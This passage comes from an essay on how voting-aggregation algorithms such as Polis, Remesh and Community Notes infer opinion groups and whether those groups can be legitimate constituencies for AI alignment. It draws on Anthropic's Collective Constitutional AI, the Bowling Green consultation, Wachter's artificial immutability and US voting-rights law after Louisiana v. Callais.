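The thirty have this power only if the algorithm separates their group from the others. If k-means instead puts the group of 50 together with 450 of the others, support for the second statement is 99% in one half and 93% in the other, and its score rises from 0.40 to 0.92 with no change in votes. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five.

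A near-veto also helps a group block instructions without helping it get the ones it needs. Among the ten raters, A's six members approved three instructions about formatting, and B's four approved only the one about medical conditions. If we treat A and B as the groups and count every instruction a rater didn't approve as a disagreement, the medical instruction scores 1/8 × 5/6, or 0.10, and each formatting instruction scores 7/8 × 1/6, or 0.15. All three formatting instructions then rank above the medical one that B's members need, whereas justified representation guaranteed the medical instruction a place.

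### When one set of groups misleads

Remesh, the platform whose data Revel and colleagues used, usually starts from groups that the organisers name, such as Israelis and Palestinians. It scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Blair and colleagues show that this can reverse Polis's ranking. Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 people approve each of two statements. The first statement has 60% approval in both groups, so it scores 0.60 on Remesh and 0.36 on Polis. All 30 members of the small group approve the second, but only 30 of the larger group do, so it scores 0.43 on both. Polis therefore ranks the second statement higher, even though most of the larger group doesn't support it.

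Their main criticism applies to both platforms because each relies on a single division of the participants. In survey data from the 2007 French presidential election, 47% of voters approved of François Bayrou, a centrist with support across the spectrum. The Polis method ranked him eleventh of twelve candidates because of where k-means happened to draw the group boundaries, while two measures that don't depend on a single division ranked him first.

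Missing votes seem to make the problem worse. When Blair and colleagues hid most of the French votes and imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show, Polis's rankings became negatively correlated with those from the full data. In a public collection of Polis consultations, the median consultation has only 15.5% of the possible votes.

This test was probably harsher than real use. The reconstruction of Polis drops anyone with fewer than seven votes. With 16 candidates and a random 15% of the votes visible, only about 15 of the 2,597 voters in the 2002 election would remain, and no clustering of 15 people is reliable. A consultation with hundreds of statements can be equally sparse and still have dozens of votes from each person. The result for Bayrou is more worrying because no votes were missing.

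Blair and colleagues propose using every statement to divide the participants. To score statement x, their method takes each other statement y, compares support for x among those who approved y and those who didn't, and averages the results. In one version, x scores highest when many people approve it and those people disagree with one another about the other statements. Nobody belongs to a fixed group, so no one's influence depends on the number of clusters. But influence still depends on which topics people write about, because every statement counts equally in the average. A faction that submits forty statements about parking makes disagreement over parking count forty times, unless a moderator removes the duplicates.

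### A constitution from two opinion groups

In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Their method, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), extends Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles.

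The 1,002 participants resembled US adults in age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools, and they screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed statements they judged to be duplicate, hateful, unintelligible or irrelevant, which left 275. They removed one statement that said the AI should report illegal activity because changing the principles couldn't give the model a way to do so.

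K-means produced two groups. The researchers ranked the statements by Polis's score and kept those above 0.723. They set this cutoff by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and taking the same number of statements from the top of the ranking, because a constitution of familiar length seemed less likely to disrupt training. This was a reasonable engineering decision, but it also determined how easily each group could veto a statement. If everyone in one group agreed with a statement, 28% of the other group could keep it out by disagreeing or passing. A longer constitution would have meant a lower cutoff, so blocking a statement would have taken more dissenters.

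Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. However, they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether this version behaved as the public wanted.

The two groups, which the paper calls A and B, had little role in the process as groups. Participants could write statements, vote, and send comments through a feedback form. But the process, which ran from recruitment through collecting and editing input to training and testing the models, had no stage at which A or B could choose a spokesperson or correct its description. The score also tended to exclude statements on which the groups voted differently, so the constitution mostly contained what A and B had in common.

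Huang and colleagues describe the method as one approach to a fair process because every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote. This claim concerns fairness to individuals, so it does not depend on whether k-means found any groups, or how many.

### Bowling Green's 8,000 participants

A larger consultation ran in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county from 14 February to 17 March 2025, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas*. Nearly 8,000 residents cast more than a million votes on 3,940 ideas for the area's next 25 years. On average, each resident voted on about 125 ideas, or 3% of the total. Moderators had a large influence on which ideas people saw. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that residents had submitted about 5,500 statements by early March, and that moderators had cut these to nearly 3,500, mainly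 by removing redundant ones.

The organisers collected votes through Polis but mostly grouped ideas rather than people. A Google tool built on Gemini models sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. The timeline in the BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) gives neither the number of opinion groups nor any role for them. About 100 volunteers, recruited with the help of local leaders, made the recommendations. They met monthly in eight groups on subjects such as housing and public health, and combined the public's votes with their own discussions. A consultancy worked their reports into nine priority initiatives, and the organisers presented the plan to the county's governing court on 30 April 2026.

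The volunteers could therefore argue, explain themselves and change the wording, while the other residents supplied evidence. In Coyne's terms, the 8,000 were closer to informants than to people with authority of their own. Their votes still had some influence. The county's chief executive told the Bowling Green Daily News, in *What Could BG Be?*, that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive, and the plan includes it. But an overall figure can't show whether any group objected. If a group containing a fifth of the voters had unanimously opposed the idea and everyone else had supported it, the overall figure would still have been 80%, but Polis's score would have been close to zero.

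Staff at the Warren County Planning Commission later re-sorted the same votes into the county's land-use planning categories and produced a "community consensus index", according to the commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026). Residents who voted in 2025 had no way to know that staff would sort their votes this way.

Opinion data helped the planners decide what to build, but they decided who was owed special support by looking at people's circumstances rather than their ideas or opinions. One initiative in the plan promises career programmes designed for immigrants, military veterans, people with criminal records, first-generation college students, and parents or carers returning to work. These are groups in Young's structural sense, because their members face similar obstacles whatever they think about the riverfront.

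### An objection from the Netherlands

Connor describes a smaller case in which someone did dispute Polis's results. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small city near Amsterdam, ran one experiment with Polis and found "no substantive connections between the statements" it had presented as a consensus. His association stopped using it. He thinks people can reach a consensus only by talking in the same room.

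Connor argues that de la Rive Box sees consensus as something people achieve in discussion, whereas the developers of Polis see it as a pattern that already exists in the votes. Connor found no other public criticism like de la Rive Box's, so his experience may be unusual. He was also an organiser and could choose another tool, while a participant who thought the algorithm had misdescribed a group would have had no comparable power.

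Newer experiments move further from discussion. Using data from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, the Polis team had Claude summarise the participants' comments and then write new statements likely to win agreement. The developers imagined participants voting on these statements, which would test the summaries indirectly. But people can't tell from a "disagree" vote what a summary got wrong, and Connor notes that the team did not add a separate step for people to check the summaries.

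The developers don't claim that voting is enough on its own. The Computational Democracy Project publishes a guide by Barry, *Integrating Polis with Citizens Assemblies*, which describes six ways to combine the platform with in-person meetings. An assembly would provide the debate that Polis leaves out, but its members wouldn't necessarily be delegates of the opinion groups.

### Community Notes, which has no groups

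In the social network X's Community Notes system, users write notes correcting posts, and other contributors rate how helpful the notes are. According to Blair and colleagues, a model uses past ratings to estimate each rater's viewpoint and each note's quality. X shows a note beside a post only if contributors with meaningfully different viewpoints have found it helpful.

The technique is called matrix factorisation. In a stripped-down version, each rater has a viewpoint v, each note has a quality q and a slant s, and the model predicts the rating as

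q + v × s.

Suppose raters on one side have a v of −1 and raters on the other have a v of 1. The first side gives a partisan note an average rating of 0.9 and the other side gives it 0.1, which fits a quality of 0.5 and a slant of −0.4. A second note gets 0.7 from both sides, so its quality is 0.7 and its slant is 0. If 80% of the raters belong to the first side, the partisan note has the higher average rating, 0.74 against 0.70, but the second note ranks first by quality.

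Giving each rater a position on a scale avoids several problems with clusters. Nobody has to choose how many groups there are, and a single answer doesn't move a rater near the middle from one group to another. If the toxicity clusters in the value-profile study are really sections of a scale, a position on that scale also describes them more accurately.

But such a position gives a rater even less to share with others than a cluster does. People can't claim membership in it, and it has no boundary that a delegate could use to decide whom to represent. A rater could dispute an estimate of −0.6 by pointing to ratings that didn't reflect a political view, but would have to do it alone. That may be acceptable for deciding which notes to publish, because X uses the estimates to find notes that readers on different sides can trust, which doesn't require treating anyone as a constituency.

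### Comparing ways to select opinions

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, February 2026) compared several methods for choosing a short list of opinions. It tested them all on the same Remesh discussions about the right to protest, in which around 300 Americans wrote opinions and voted on some of one another's. The measures included how many people approved of nothing on the list, whether the list contained an opinion acceptable to all political groups, and how well it covered the full range of views.

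No method was best at everything. Choosing the most popular opinions left at least as many people unrepresented as choosing at random. Choosing opinions by their approval rate in the political group that approved of them least was best for finding common ground, but it usually left more people unrepresented than methods based on justified representation. A new method that also requires the chosen opinions to differ from one another represented the most people when the list had only two or three places.

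Participants placed themselves in these political groups by choosing labels from "very liberal" to "very conservative". Hafid and colleagues consider the need for such labels a drawback, because the data is sensitive and may be of poor quality. Their own method uses only votes. On this evidence, a developer doesn't need to name groups to make a short list on which most people find something they approve of.

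However, the evidence is thin. Only two of the six questions were controversial, and one had just 105 participants. Remesh had predicted the missing votes, although the findings also held in data from a virtual UK citizens' assembly. The measure of fairness between political groups is also weak, because it takes the median of the five groups' rates of unrepresented people. A list could leave two groups entirely unrepresented and still get a good result. Hafid and colleagues chose the median to stop one badly served group from dominating the result, but that group is the one maximin is meant to protect.

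### What citizens want from representatives

None of these comparisons asked people how they want others to represent them. Blumenau, Wolkenstein and Wratil, in *Citizens' Preferences for Multidimensional Representation*, put this question to people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. They asked about six aspects of a representative:

- sharing the citizen's policy views
- sharing characteristics such as gender or ethnicity
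- coming from the citizen's own district or another one
- how the representative justifies positions
- independence from the party
- sensitivity to the threat of losing an election.

In part of the study, respondents chose between pairs of imaginary politicians whose features varied. Their choices show how much weight people give to each feature when they can't have them all.

Respondents cared a great deal about policy views. Shared characteristics ranked fourth of the six overall, but third among people from ethnic minorities or with a migrant background. Most people did not mind whether a representative came from their own district, but they wanted one from their preferred party.

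The ranking offers some support for preference types, since people seem to want a representative who agrees with them more than one who resembles them. But respondents were choosing between politicians, not between a politician and a cluster that nobody had joined. The population-wide average would also give developers a reason to drop identity groups, even though minority respondents, who have the most to lose from that decision, value those groups more.

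Another finding counts against the argument that a constituency needs accountability. Respondents were largely indifferent to whether a politician responds to the threat of electoral punishment, once the researchers separated this from whether the politician advances their views. One explanation is that people value accountability for its results. If a politician already does what they want, fear of the voters adds nothing. The threat matters when representatives stop doing what people want, or when those in charge are measuring the wrong thing, as with the dietary advice. People can also be entitled to a power they seldom think about, such as the right to a lawyer, which most people rarely consider.

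### How represented people felt by eight models

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people directly whether language models represented them. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers reasonable. They recruited a sample of 1,208 people that resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. For each question, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

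For each question, the researchers then used a version of Polis's method to group the people who had answered it by their votes. Each group counts as one perspective. A model covers a perspective if the group's members give the model's answer an average rating of at least 4, and the model's score is the average share of perspectives it covers.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every cluster felt represented on every question. Even when only one of the eight models had to satisfy a cluster, the score was only 0.69. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so these figures don't describe current systems, but the method can be used on newer ones.

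How informative the scores are depends on the clusters, many of which must be tiny. About 60 people answered each question. A model that covered exactly one cluster per question would score 0.169, which implies roughly six clusters for a typical question. The largest held 52% of participants on average, so the other five shared about 29 people, or about six each. One of the six perspectives on gun control came from about 5% of participants, or around three people. Under the unweighted score, one of those three changing their mind can affect the result as much as half the sample doing so. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a score that weights clusters by size, on which the models averaged 0.48.

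Averaging ratings creates another difficulty. If three members of a cluster give an answer the top rating of 5 and two give it 2, the average is 3.8, and the perspective counts as uncovered although most of its holders feel fully represented. This may have happened often. On the weighted version, seven of the eight models did worse than a model that satisfied only the largest cluster each time. One possible reason, Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, is that people who hold the same view don't all agree about whether an answer represents it.

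If the members of a cluster can't agree on whether a paragraph represents them, they may not agree on who should represent them, which is a problem for treating the clusters as constituencies. The clusters are based on people's votes, but k-means determined the boundaries, the silhouette score determined the number of clusters, and participants never saw the result. This weakens Poole-Dayan and colleagues' argument that the clusters reflect how people understand one another's views and aren't imposed by an external algorithm.

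On the 15 political questions that the study shares with an earlier study of political slant, people tended to judge the models that covered more perspectives as more slanted. The correlation was only −0.41 across seven models, which could easily be chance. Even so, a model that seems less slanted doesn't necessarily represent more perspectives, because a bland answer can avoid offending people without representing their views.

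### Acceptance and entitlement

Whether surveys can reveal anything about legitimacy depends partly on what makes representation legitimate. Saward and other theorists on whom Blumenau and colleagues draw believe it is acceptance by the people represented. If they are right, evidence about what people accept bears directly on the question. But participants in the OvertonBench study judged whether an answer reflected their own opinion. Nobody told them that six particular people were their group and that a model of those people's preferences would act for them, so they neither accepted nor rejected such a claim.

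Acceptance can also be poorly informed, as when people have adapted to bad treatment or, like group B's members, don't yet know what is making them ill. And if a group accepts something on average, that doesn't count as acceptance by the members who disagree.

If legitimacy requires authorisation, good ratings don't establish it, even when they come from well-informed people. A tenant may like the new kitchen and still object that the landlord installed it without asking. Low ratings don't prove illegitimacy either, because people who lost a fair vote may dislike the outcome but have no complaint about how it was decided.

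Researchers can answer more practical questions by observation, such as whether members know about their group, whether they can object, and whether objecting changes anything. In Bowling Green, only the volunteers could change the wording. In Anthropic's consultation, individuals could affect the result, but neither of the two groups had a way to act collectively.

A developer could test whether inferred groups can act as constituencies by showing people the description of their cluster, letting them meet and rewrite it, and having them elect a delegate with some power over the next release. Six months later, the developer would check how many members still recognised the group, had raised a problem nobody had asked about, or had tried to replace the delegate. The developer would also need to compare these groups with randomly chosen ones given the same opportunities. If the random groups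 did just as well, the meetings and elections would have created the constituency without any contribution from the clustering.

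## How the law treats inferred and self-identified groups

Legislators create groups too. A tax law with an income threshold divides a country in two, but the people above the threshold aren't usually considered a community. In *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976), the American legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that courts should use the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection of the laws to protect social groups, such as Black Americans. He distinguished these from classes that exist only because a statute created them.

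### Social groups and statutory classes

Fiss holds that a social group exists apart from its members. People can discuss the same group over a century even though its membership has completely changed. The members' status also depends on the group's status. If the group loses standing, so does each member, whatever that person has done. A statutory class, such as one defined by an income threshold, has neither feature. If legislators repeal the threshold, the class disappears and nobody's social standing changes.

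Fiss wanted courts to look for harm to a group's status. He rejected asking only whether officials had treated like cases alike, because he thought identical treatment of people with very different advantages can preserve the inequality between them. The Supreme Court took a different approach in *Washington v. Davis*, also in 1976. *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* explains that the decision stopped courts from using the clause to correct unequal effects alone, except where a statute or regulation required it.

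In *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, Young agrees with Fiss that we can understand unequal status only by thinking about social groups. But she finds his concept of a group "too naturalistic and reifying", meaning that it treats groups as natural objects. This fits her view that social groups arise from how people deal with one another. If she is right, new groups can form and old ones can change, so courts can't permanently settle which groups exist.

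A preference type is much closer to a statutory class than to a social group. The developer's settings create it, and it disappears when the developer changes them. An algorithm can still make what happens to one stranger depend on what others do. If a lender's model groups you with people who then default, you may pay more for your next loan, which is a real cost even though it isn't a loss of status in Fiss's sense.

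### Dog owners and groups nobody can describe

In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter (2022) asks whether the law protects people from decisions of this kind. Companies already sort people into groups such as dog owners, sad teenagers, video gamers and gamblers, and use the groups to choose advertisements or set prices. These labels are easy to understand, but other groups are based on mouse movements, web traffic or the pixels in a picture, and may have no description that a person could understand.

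Anti-discrimination law already protects members of a group that turns out to be a stand-in for women or an ethnic minority. Wachter is interested in groups with no such link, which she believes are the usual case.

Suppose a lender charges two percentage points more interest to applicants who move the mouse in a certain pattern, and the pattern is equally common in both sexes and every ethnic group. On a £10,000 loan, these applicants pay about £200 more a year for a reason they can't discover, and no protected category covers them.

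Wachter considers three ways to bring such people under the law, and finds that none works directly.

The most obvious way to extend legal protection to algorithmic groups is to show that they resemble groups the law already protects. Courts and scholars have justified protection by pointing to traits that people can't change or that are irrelevant to the decision, a history of oppression, and social salience. Algorithmic groups typically lack these features. The European Court of Justice has also long resisted adding to the list of protected grounds.

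Another argument starts from Wachter's reading of the law, on which discrimination is wrong because the discriminator ranks one group below another in moral worth. A lender who has never heard of the mouse pattern can't think less of people for showing it.

She then considers the law's purpose, which many scholars say is to remove differences between certain groups or give them a level playing field. Applying that aim requires showing that some groups do better than others, which may be impossible with algorithmic groups.

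Wachter still thinks these people deserve protection, because theories of equality that disagree about much else share a concern with basic rights, freedoms, and access to goods and services. People need these to direct their own lives. Someone refused a loan because of how they move their mouse loses the same opportunity as someone refused because of their religion. Like Raz's account of rights, this argument is based on people's interests, so the members of a group don't have to know one another or act together to deserve protection.

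### Artificial immutability

Lawyers often call a trait immutable if people can't change it. Owning a dog isn't immutable in that sense. But suppose a company infers dog ownership from a woman's browsing, and she gives the dog away. She may stay in the category, and she won't know what else to change. Wachter's theory is that algorithmic groups act in practice as if they were immutable characteristics. She names five sources of this artificial immutability, and the lender's rule could have all of them:

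- opacity: the applicant can't see how the model reached its result
- vagueness: nobody can say exactly which movements count
- instability: the pattern may change when the lender retrains the model
- involuntariness and invisibility: the applicant never agreed to join the group and doesn't know about it
- lack of a social concept: no ordinary word exists for people who move a mouse that way.

She contrasts such rules with good decision criteria, which are stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable. A driving test comes fairly close. Its requirements are public and seldom change, so a learner who fails knows what to practise. They also relate to driving, and few people object to them.

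Raters in MaxMin-RLHF face most of the same difficulties as the loan applicants, but they usually have much less at stake. Getting a longer answer than one wanted is hardly the loss of a basic good. Wachter's reasoning would apply more strongly if a company reused the type in hiring or insurance, or if the system's answers affected someone's health, as the dietary advice does for group B.

A critic could say that the theory describes a fault in decisions rather than a new kind of group. If applicants suffer because they can't understand or influence a rule, each could have an individual right to an explanation and to a sensible rule. Wachter connects her proposal to earlier work on a "right to reasonable inferences". The objection resembles Preda's point about the cyclists, and it is probably correct that the right belongs to individuals. But an explanation given to one applicant won't show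 that thousands of others paid more for the same reason, so investigators may still need group-level evidence.

A harder problem is that the lender could remove most of the artificial immutability and keep the higher price. If it announced that dog owners would pay £200 more, left the rule unchanged for ten years, and showed that dog owners default slightly more often, everyone could understand the rule and avoid the charge. That would still leave open whether it is acceptable to charge people more for owning a dog, and the five sources don't help to answer this. Wachter's requirement of ethical acceptability covers the question, but someone would have to supply the moral argument.

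### Privacy for a group whose members don't know about it

Privacy law might offer protection where anti-discrimination law doesn't, but European data protection law largely covers information that identifies a particular person. A company can remove the names from its records and still group people by behaviour, learn what each group tends to do, and treat its members accordingly. No individual owns the pattern that defines the group, so no one can claim it as personal data.

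Supporters of group privacy argue that people grouped by an algorithm share an interest in how others describe the group and use that description. They propose a limited right to manage the group's identity, which courts or regulators would weigh against individual privacy and the benefits of data analysis.

The proposal draws on an 1890 argument by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who based privacy on the right to an "inviolate personality". Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, develops this by treating information about people as part of who they are. On his view, adding to that information without someone's consent wrongs them even if nothing bad follows. Supporters of group privacy extend the idea to groups, whose identity consists of the rules that define them and the predictions others make about them.

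This extension is difficult to defend for a group that has no identity until an algorithm runs. Unlike a person, a latent cluster has no earlier view of itself that a false label could contradict. The extension is easier to defend if the interest belongs to the members jointly, as with Jones's pedestrians. Each member may have only a slight interest in what a lender infers from mouse movements, but together their interests could justify a duty on the lender to stop making those inferences.

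Someone also has to exercise the right. Profiled people often can't see how others are treated, and members of an inferred group may not know the group exists. A regulator or independent auditor could act for them, as a guardian acts for a small child. This arrangement makes sense under the interest theory of rights, because a right-holder needn't be able to act.

But a guardian can get to know the child, whereas a regulator may have only a list of members and their scores. The members may also want different things. Suppose a classification lowers the insurance premiums of 70 people in a group and raises those of the other 30. The regulator can't protect "the group's interest" without first deciding whose interest counts. Asking the members for their views would mean linking anonymous records back to names, which would reduce their individual privacy. A company could instead publish the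 rule and let people check whether it fits them. Dog owners could do this easily, but people couldn't tell whether a rule about pixels fits them.

### Identity and shared preference in US voting law

The law can protect a group without consulting its members. For example, a regulator could forbid a pricing rule that disadvantages dog owners without asking any of them. Claims about representation have required more evidence of agreement within the group. Minority voters who say that an electoral map weakens their votes have had to show that they vote alike, while a woman who sues an employer for sex discrimination needn't show that women agree about anything.

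Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, as Congress amended it in 1982, prohibits electoral rules that give racial and language minorities less opportunity than other voters to elect representatives of their choice. Justice Elena Kagan gives an example of how a map can do this in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). A round district in the middle of a state is 90% Black, and the five districts around it are 90% white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. Legislators then cut the circle into six slices and put one in each of six new districts. If the districts have equal populations, each is now about 23% Black, and Black voters can no longer elect anyone they prefer.

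The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thornburg v. Gingles*, decided in 1986, set three conditions for challenging such a map:

1. The minority is large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district.
2. The minority is politically cohesive, which means that its members mostly support the same candidates.
3. The majority votes together often enough that it usually defeats those candidates.

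A court then had to consider all the circumstances. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that in *Gingles* these included the legacy of official discrimination in voting, education, housing, employment and health services, as well as campaign appeals to racial prejudice.

Shared identity was therefore never enough, and the Court has long held that officials who assume people of one race think alike are stereotyping them. Shared preference isn't enough either. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Court decided that federal judges can't hear complaints that an electoral map unfairly favours one party. If legislators scatter a party's voters across six districts, those voters have no federal claim on that ground, even though, unlike members of a preference type, they chose their party, know its name and can help pick its leaders.

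A successful challenge leads to a district where minority voters are numerous enough to elect the candidate they prefer, but everyone who lives there can vote, so the minority doesn't get a representative of its own. The statute also states that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its numbers.

### Measuring political cohesion

Challengers have to prove cohesion from past elections. Because ballots are secret, analysts usually can't see how any individual voted, and must work from the totals in each precinct, a small area with its own count. Suppose a candidate wins 74% of the vote in a precinct where 80% of voters are Black and the rest are white. In a precinct with the opposite proportions, the candidate wins 26%. If b and w are the shares of Black and white voters who support the candidate, then

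0.8b + 0.2w = 0.74

0.2b + 0.8w = 0.26.

The solution is b = 0.9 and w = 0.1, so Black voters look highly cohesive and white voters vote against them. With many precincts, analysts fit a line through the results instead, a method called ecological regression.

The calculation assumes that each group votes the same way in both precincts. But the totals would be identical if race made no difference and 74% of all voters in one precinct supported the candidate, compared with 26% in the other. Relying on the totals alone would risk the ecological fallacy again, so analysts look for further evidence, such as precincts where nearly everyone belongs to one group.

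A court starts with people who already belong to a racial or language group and asks whether their choices are similar, whereas clustering forms groups from the choices themselves. Neither kind of group among the ten raters would pass an analogous test. Identity groups A and B both lean towards style 1, so neither outvotes the other's favourite. The three style-2 raters always agree and are always outvoted, but they would fail because they have only that preference in common.

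The four members of B with the medical condition would also fail a test of cohesion, because nothing in the record shows that they make similar choices about diet. Such a test can identify people who repeatedly lose votes, but it misses people who share a problem that was never put to a vote, so protection from harm should not depend on it.

### What *Louisiana v. Callais* changed

After the 2020 census, Louisiana, whose population is about a third Black, adopted a map with one majority-Black congressional district out of six. A federal judge found that the map probably violated section 2. The state then drew a second majority-Black district, which ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, and other voters challenged it as an unconstitutional use of race.

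On 29 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with them by six votes to three. It held that complying with section 2 can justify drawing a district by race only where section 2, correctly understood, requires the district, and that section 2 did not require this one. The Court kept the *Gingles* framework but changed what challengers must prove at every step.

| Step | Before *Callais* | After *Callais* |
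|---|---|---|
| Showing that a district is possible | Draw a reasonable district with a minority majority | Draw it without using race as a criterion, and meet all the state's legitimate goals, including political ones |
| Cohesion and bloc voting | Show that minority and majority voters support different candidates | Show a racial difference that party affiliation doesn't explain |
| All the circumstances | Consider past discrimination and its present effects along with current conditions | Focus on intentional discrimination in voting today, and give older history and wider social inequality much less weight |

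The change to cohesion matters most for the question of groups. Suppose 90% of Black voters and 12% of white voters are Democrats, everyone else is a Republican, and people always vote for their party. Under the old test, the 78-point gap between Black and white support for the Democratic candidate was strong evidence. But Black and white Democrats vote identically, as do Black and white Republicans, so the gap is zero once analysts control for party.

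After *Callais*, the minority must share a preference that goes with its racial identity and isn't simply a preference for a party. The voting pattern in *Gingles* could still count as evidence of this, because party couldn't explain why Black and white voters in the same party supported different candidates.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, argued that without this control, a party could present a complaint about partisan maps as a complaint about race to get around *Rucho*. Kagan replied that party is how most voters express the preferences that cohesion is supposed to measure, so the control removes the evidence that challengers need. Who is right depends mainly on what section 2 prohibits. Ruling out a partisan motive makes sense if the aim is to detect legislators who acted because of race, but if it is to find minorities who can't elect anyone, voters in the sliced circle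 have lost just as much whatever the motive.

The majority says that a challenger's evidence must support "a strong inference" of intentional discrimination, but needn't prove it. Kagan thinks this in practice requires challengers to prove intent, and Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* similarly describes the decision as reducing section 2 to a ban on deliberate vote dilution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), some states were considering or had already adopted maps without certain majority-minority districts by mid-May.

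The majority does use groups based on preference alone, but only as a standard of comparison. To decide how much opportunity minority voters should have, it compares them with a randomly selected set of voters who share some preference, perhaps for a party or a policy. Minority voters are entitled to the same chance of winning that these voters would have under the state's lawful criteria. No one suggests that members of the preference group are owed a district.

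### Communities that residents describe themselves

American mapmakers also try to keep communities of interest together. In a 1995 case that the *Callais* majority quotes, the Court listed respect for "communities defined by actual shared interests" among the traditional principles of districting. California's constitution describes such a community as neighbouring people with common social and economic interests, and excludes ties to parties, incumbents and candidates. A fishing port or a valley that depends on one irrigation system could qualify even if its residents vote differently.

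Residents can draw the boundaries of their community on a map, explain what they have in common, and defend both at a public hearing. When hundreds do so, analysts may need to group the submissions. Suppose one resident marks ten blocks around a port, another marks eight, and six blocks appear on both maps. Together the maps cover twelve blocks, so the six shared blocks are a 50% overlap. An analyst who merges maps with at least 40% overlap will report one community, and an analyst who requires 60% will report two.

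The analyst's settings therefore matter as much here as they do for preference types. But people wrote the descriptions before anyone grouped them, and they can read the result and object if the analyst has joined two places that have little to do with each other. Well-organised residents will probably send in more maps, so a commission also has to look for communities that sent none.

This kind of recognition is fairly weak. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Callais* that the Constitution doesn't require states to follow traditional districting criteria. And a community that persuades a commission to keep it in one district still shares its representative with everyone else in that district.

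A developer could use the same method by asking raters to describe, in their own words, any group whose needs the system overlooks. An algorithm could sort the descriptions, and the raters could correct the results. Group B's members might then find one another through four separate complaints about feeling ill, even if none had yet linked the illness to the dietary advice.
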